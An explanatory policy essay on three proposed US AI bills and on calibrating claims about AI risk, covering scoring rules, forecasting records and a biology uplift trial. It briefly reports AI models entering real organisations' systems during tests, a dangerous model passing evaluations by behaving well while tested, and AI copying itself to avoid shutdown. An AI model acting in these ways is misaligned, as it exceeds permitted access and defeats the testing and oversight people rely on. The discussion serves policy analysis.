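By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference from the others |
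|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Government approval needed before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

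In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Senator Schiff wrote that "we failed on social media (and still are)" and that Congress could not fail again on AI. If the failure was that Congress did not stop feeds from polarising the country, the evidence that they did so is weak. Congress more clearly failed to make the platforms share their data, so it argued for years about a question that research could have narrowed. That lesson supports the parts of these proposals that would produce evidence more than it supports a licence.

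The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have better evidence of a problem than the sponsors of the filter bubble bill had in 2019. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs said that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". In Anthropic's four incidents, a mistake had left the models connected to the internet, so they had not broken out, but they did enter real systems. These incidents are a strong reason to require incident reports and secure testing, though they don't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

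The FRONTIER Act needs the least evidence to justify it. The original version, introduced in July, required large developers to publish information about their models, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These are mostly process rules. The government's power to block a dangerous model also answers the objection that reports change nothing. But without binding standards, a developer may not know in advance what would lead the government to use it.

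The MONITOR Act resembles the licence in the worked example. It would require approval for every advanced model, so it would impose a burden even if none turned out to be dangerous. The case for it depends on serious harm being likely, or being so large that even a low probability is enough. It also depends on the tests, because if a dangerous model could pass by behaving well during testing, the licence would prevent much less harm than its supporters expect.

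The SAFE AI Act combines measures that need different amounts of evidence. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This rule needs relatively little proof in advance, because a company whose models do no harm would pay few claims. It would work poorly for a disaster that cost more than the company could pay. Limits on capability growth need the strongest justification, since they could delay useful products as well as dangerous ones. The best argument for them is that once AI does most of the research on better AI, people may have too little time to notice and correct a mistake.

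Hashim and colleagues consider timing the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt models by emergency order would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would be 32 times as long by then. An early emergency power makes sense for irreversible harm. But if the duties to report incidents and admit evaluators were among the delayed measures, the government could stop a model long before it had a reliable way of knowing when it should. Congress could avoid this by starting the reporting duties immediately and leaving the more burdensome restrictions until later.

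## How can claims about AI risk be kept calibrated?

Whether it is worth requiring a licence for advanced AI models depends on how likely serious harm is, and legislators have to rely on other people's estimates of that. Estimates are calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted, so that those given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Researchers can check the calibration of forecasts about what AI will be able to do, because many of them prove right or wrong within a few years. They can't do this for forecasts of catastrophe, so people who make those forecasts need other ways to keep them in line with the evidence.

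### How to score a forecast

A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains every second day. The first gives a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while the second always says 50%. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps people decide whether to take an umbrella.

The Brier score distinguishes between them. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

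Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The forecaster who is always certain and right about rain scores 0, and the one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose Priya and Tom each forecast five events for the coming year.

| Invented event | Priya | Tom | Happened? | Priya's squared gap | Tom's squared gap |
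|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model passes a new mathematics test | 80% | 100% | Yes | 0.04 | 0 |
| Congress passes an AI licensing law | 30% | 90% | No | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| A company reports a break-in by its model | 70% | 100% | Yes | 0.09 | 0 |
| A court strikes down a state AI law | 20% | 0% | No | 0.04 | 0 |
| A leading AI company closes | 10% | 0% | No | 0.01 | 0 |
| **Brier score (average)** | | | | **0.054** | **0.162** |

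Tom was closer than Priya on four of the five events, but one confident mistake made his score three times as bad as hers. Five events are too few to separate skill from luck.

Suppose they also forecast whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Priya says 10% and Tom says 0.1%. If there is no catastrophe, Tom's squared gap is 0.000001 and Priya's is 0.01, so Tom scores better. But even if Priya were right that the risk is 10%, Tom would score better nine times out of ten. If a catastrophe does happen and people survive to score the forecasts, Priya scores better, but a single event cannot show that 10% was a better estimate than 60%.

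Their records on ordinary events would not settle the matter either, because rare events hardly affect the score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 rare events and 50 that are as uncertain as a coin toss. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only guesses at the others scores 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the others scores about 0.1, which is better.

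In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who is identical except for never going below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart with the Brier score would take a record of about a trillion forecasts. The logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily, would require about a hundred million.

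The choice of score also affects which mistakes are penalized most. Under the logarithmic score, anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so Narayanan and Kapoor think unsure forecasters have a reason to aim high. The Brier score can favor forecasts that are too low. *The problem with the Brier score* shows that if the true chance of an event is 10%, a forecast of 0% scores better on average than one of 25%, so a person who called a real danger impossible would beat a person who exaggerated it.

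Earthquake forecasters also have limited data for testing their forecasts, but they can divide a map into thousands of cells and score the forecast for each one. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends checking, before looking at any results, whether the expected amount of data could distinguish one forecast from another. Forecasts of human extinction would fail that check because there is only one case to observe.

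### The record on capabilities

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

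Todd's own forecasts were among the misses. He expected the top score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, to reach 32% by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a better forecast, in which the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040.

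Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can be as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

The misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests. If AI improves faster than people expect, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue will all be wrong in the same direction, so a dozen misses may amount to one mistake. Forecasters also got some things right. Most expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd agrees that the effect has been small.

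An older set of forecasts has similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from a 2022 tournament. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, while experts had given 8.6%. But both groups overestimated progress in green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that assumed every trend would continue.

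The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel about AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts for an AI that could outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. A headline giving 2050 as the expected date would leave out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree before 2100. Together, the experts' two answers imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

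The panel also predicted METR's time horizon for the end of 2026, at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. The median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a new model before the survey closed.

The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress, and it has published its forecasts in enough detail for others to check them. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that estimate to 75%. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Before this update, even the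 forecaster with the shortest timeline had given only a 50% chance of such AI arriving before 2029.

Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone had sped progress up by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance. One surprise does not prove that the model was badly calibrated, because 4% events happen. But the new dates depend heavily on a single estimate, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The scenario was too fast by one measure and too slow by another.

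### A record on harms is different

These successes and failures don't show who is right about the dangers. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of existential risk. Someone can predict test scores well and still not know whether high scores lead to disaster.

The clearest test of a forecast related to harm had the opposite result from the tests on capabilities. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the 2025 biology trial before they came out. The table shows the median prediction for the share of novices who would complete the three central laboratory tasks.

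| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The overall median forecast implied that about 21 of the 77 people with AI would succeed, and four did. Superforecasters came closest, although as a group they had been among the worst at predicting AI's abilities. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, did worst, but the groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

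Claims about AI can be too weak about some things and too strong about others. Forecasters underestimated how well models would do on tests but overestimated how much the models would help beginners in the laboratory. Raising every estimate to correct the first mistake would have made the second one worse.

### Stating each step separately

A broad claim about catastrophe is easier to check one part at a time. *Why They Disagree*, a study of arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts their premises into definitions, facts, causes and moral judgements. People may be able to design an experiment to test a disputed cause, but they will need a different kind of argument for a dispute over how much future generations matter.

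Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* combines separate estimates for the steps that would lead to a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, and puts the overall probability at about 1.6%. Multiplying such estimates magnifies small differences in them. For example, a catastrophe that needs six steps has about a 5% chance of happening if each step has a 60% chance, and about 26% if each has an 80% chance.

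Bates also argues that averages are misleading when the estimates are very uncertain. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The average is 3.7%, even though two of the three possibilities are 1% or less. The average is therefore a poor guide to what the risk probably is. But a legislator comparing expected harm with the cost of a law still needs it, because the 10% case accounts for most of the expected harm.

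A risk estimate built from a list of steps will be too low if it leaves out a route to disaster that skips one of them, even if the author estimated each number carefully.

### Naming the evidence in advance

People can explain away almost any result once they know it, so it helps to ask them beforehand what would change their minds. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test.

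Models soon came close to that standard. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and that it outperformed 94% of them. Yet when Parry and colleagues later asked their own panel about a similar outbreak in 2028, the median estimate was again 0.3%. The people and the question were different, so this doesn't show that anyone went back on their word, but it does show that naming a trigger achieves little unless someone asks the same people again after the trigger occurs.

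Parry and colleagues did return to their panel's estimates. Of the 65 members who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The panel also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, and its median estimate for that case was 0.7%. If a trial does produce that result, anyone can check whether the panel's estimates change as it predicted.

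Joint studies by people who disagree use the same idea. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%.

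The participants also looked for questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, so most of this disagreement will probably outlast the decade.

But the project clarified what the two sides disagreed about. Each could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. They differed greatly on how soon AI would then replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The study cannot show how common either view is, because it had only 22 participants and the worried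 side was recruited through the funder's staff and the effective altruism community.

This method works better when the two sides can run a test immediately. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025) reports two studies agreed on by researchers with opposing views on whether political ideology affects how people respond to evidence. The researchers registered their plans and tested 6,181 Americans. The method suits questions about what AI can do now, but not questions about 2100.

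### Fixing the analysis and reporting null results

The biology trial shows why researchers should choose their main analysis before they see the data. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began, and registered their detailed plan before they knew which group each result came from. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, those with AI did significantly better at growing cells, by 79.7% to 62.5%. Among all 153 participants, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A researcher free to choose the analysis afterwards could have used the first result to claim that AI helps novices with laboratory work, or the results on the central tasks to claim that it does not.

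Registration did not fix everything. Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for success in one task after the laboratory work had ended. They disclosed the change and made it before they knew who was in which group, so it is unlikely to have favoured either side. And no plan could make up for how few people finished the trial.

They also published the effects that their null result could not rule out, which many researchers fail to do. Even if the models had tripled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have missed the effect 27% of the time. Even so, their abstract, which is all that many readers will see, says that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. That is slightly too strong for a result with such a wide confidence interval.

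### Fixed words and review dates

People understand words such as "likely" or "serious" differently, and they can even read the same number differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling someone an optimist.

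The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its probability terms fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. It rates its confidence in the evidence separately, so readers can distinguish a number based on decades of measurements from one based on judgement. Writers on AI risk could adopt the same system, though it would not stop a journalist from quoting "likely" without the scale.

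A fixed scale doesn't help if the question is unclear. When the forecasting panel answered a question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, panellists were predicting how the panel would later judge events, but its first report presented their answers as ordinary probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

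Laws also need a process for correcting errors. California reviews its definitions every year, but the department in charge can only recommend changes. An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether to renew a law, but a useful rule could lapse because they are busy with something else.

A review would be more informative if the law specified what evidence to examine. For example, Parry and colleagues' panel expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the central tasks if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A state could fund a repeat of the trial and compare the result with those forecasts. If 25% succeeded, legislators would know that the danger was growing faster than forecasters had expected.

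### Two claims rewritten

Public claims about AI are often extreme. Understanding AI, a newsletter, contrasts a writer who believes superintelligent AI will kill everyone with sceptics who consider AI practically useless. No trial can test whether AI will kill everyone, so the most careful way to state that claim is to give a named person's probability and their reasons for it. Claims about biological weapons are easier to match to evidence. The two original claims below are invented but typical of the debate.

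The overstated claim is: "AI now lets anyone build a biological weapon."

This claim fits the evidence: "In a 2025 trial, AI models probably gave novices modest help with individual laboratory tasks. Newer models may help more, but no trial has tested whether a novice could carry out an attack."

| Original | Replacement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "now" | "In a 2025 trial" and "Newer models may help more" | The trial tested models from mid-2025, and greater help since then is an inference |
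| "lets" | "probably gave … modest help" | The pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold increase in success, with an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all |
| "anyone" | "novices" | The participants were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience |
| "build a biological weapon" | "individual laboratory tasks" | The researchers supplied the materials and set each task separately |
| Nothing | "no trial has tested …" | The original hides the largest gap in the evidence |

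The dismissive claim is: "A proper trial showed that AI is no help to terrorists, so the danger is hype."

The claim could be rewritten as "In a trial, mid-2025 AI models had no detectable effect on how many novices completed the central laboratory tasks, but the results could not rule out that the models more than doubled the success rate. The trial did not test trained biologists. After seeing the result, a panel of forecasters lowered its median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%."

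"Showed that AI is no help" becomes "found no detectable effect", followed by the size of effect that the trial could have missed. The new version dates the models because later ones may be more useful. "Terrorists" becomes "novices" because a terrorist group might recruit a biologist, and nobody tested biologists, as the next sentence notes. "So the danger is hype" becomes a reduction of about a third in an estimate that was already low. Because that estimate is a judgement, the new version attributes it to forecasters. The estimate also covers accidental outbreaks, so it doesn't measure terrorism alone.

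### Does careful wording lose attention?

Campaigners may object that carefully stated uncertainty doesn't get laws passed, and they have a point, because attention can itself reduce a risk. Six of the worried participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' project lowered their estimates, and three of the six said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Attention is also scarce, and an unlikely disaster has to compete for it with events that are both likely and serious. Juliette Kayyem said at an event described in the Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* that officials spend most of their time on events of that kind.

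But a low probability can still be alarming if people understand what it means. A 0.2% chance of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people works out to an average of 200 deaths in that year. One sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity just as they would to a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

Readers also seem to lose little trust in a source that admits uncertainty. In 2020, the psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments in which about 5,800 people read facts and figures with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. A numerical range reduced trust in the figures and their source only slightly, if at all. Vague statements that a number was uncertain reduced trust more. The experiments covered topics such as unemployment and migration and measured readers'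 trust rather than legislators' votes, so they don't settle whether a cautious campaign would win fewer laws.

The filter bubble bill is some evidence that campaigners can succeed with a cautious claim if there is another good reason for the law. Thune said only that "some have suggested" a link with polarisation, and the bill still advanced once its supporters tied it to children's safety.

Not every claim about AI needs a qualification. Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests, and a senator can say so without giving a range. If the senator goes on to say how likely a catastrophe is, that estimate should come with a range.
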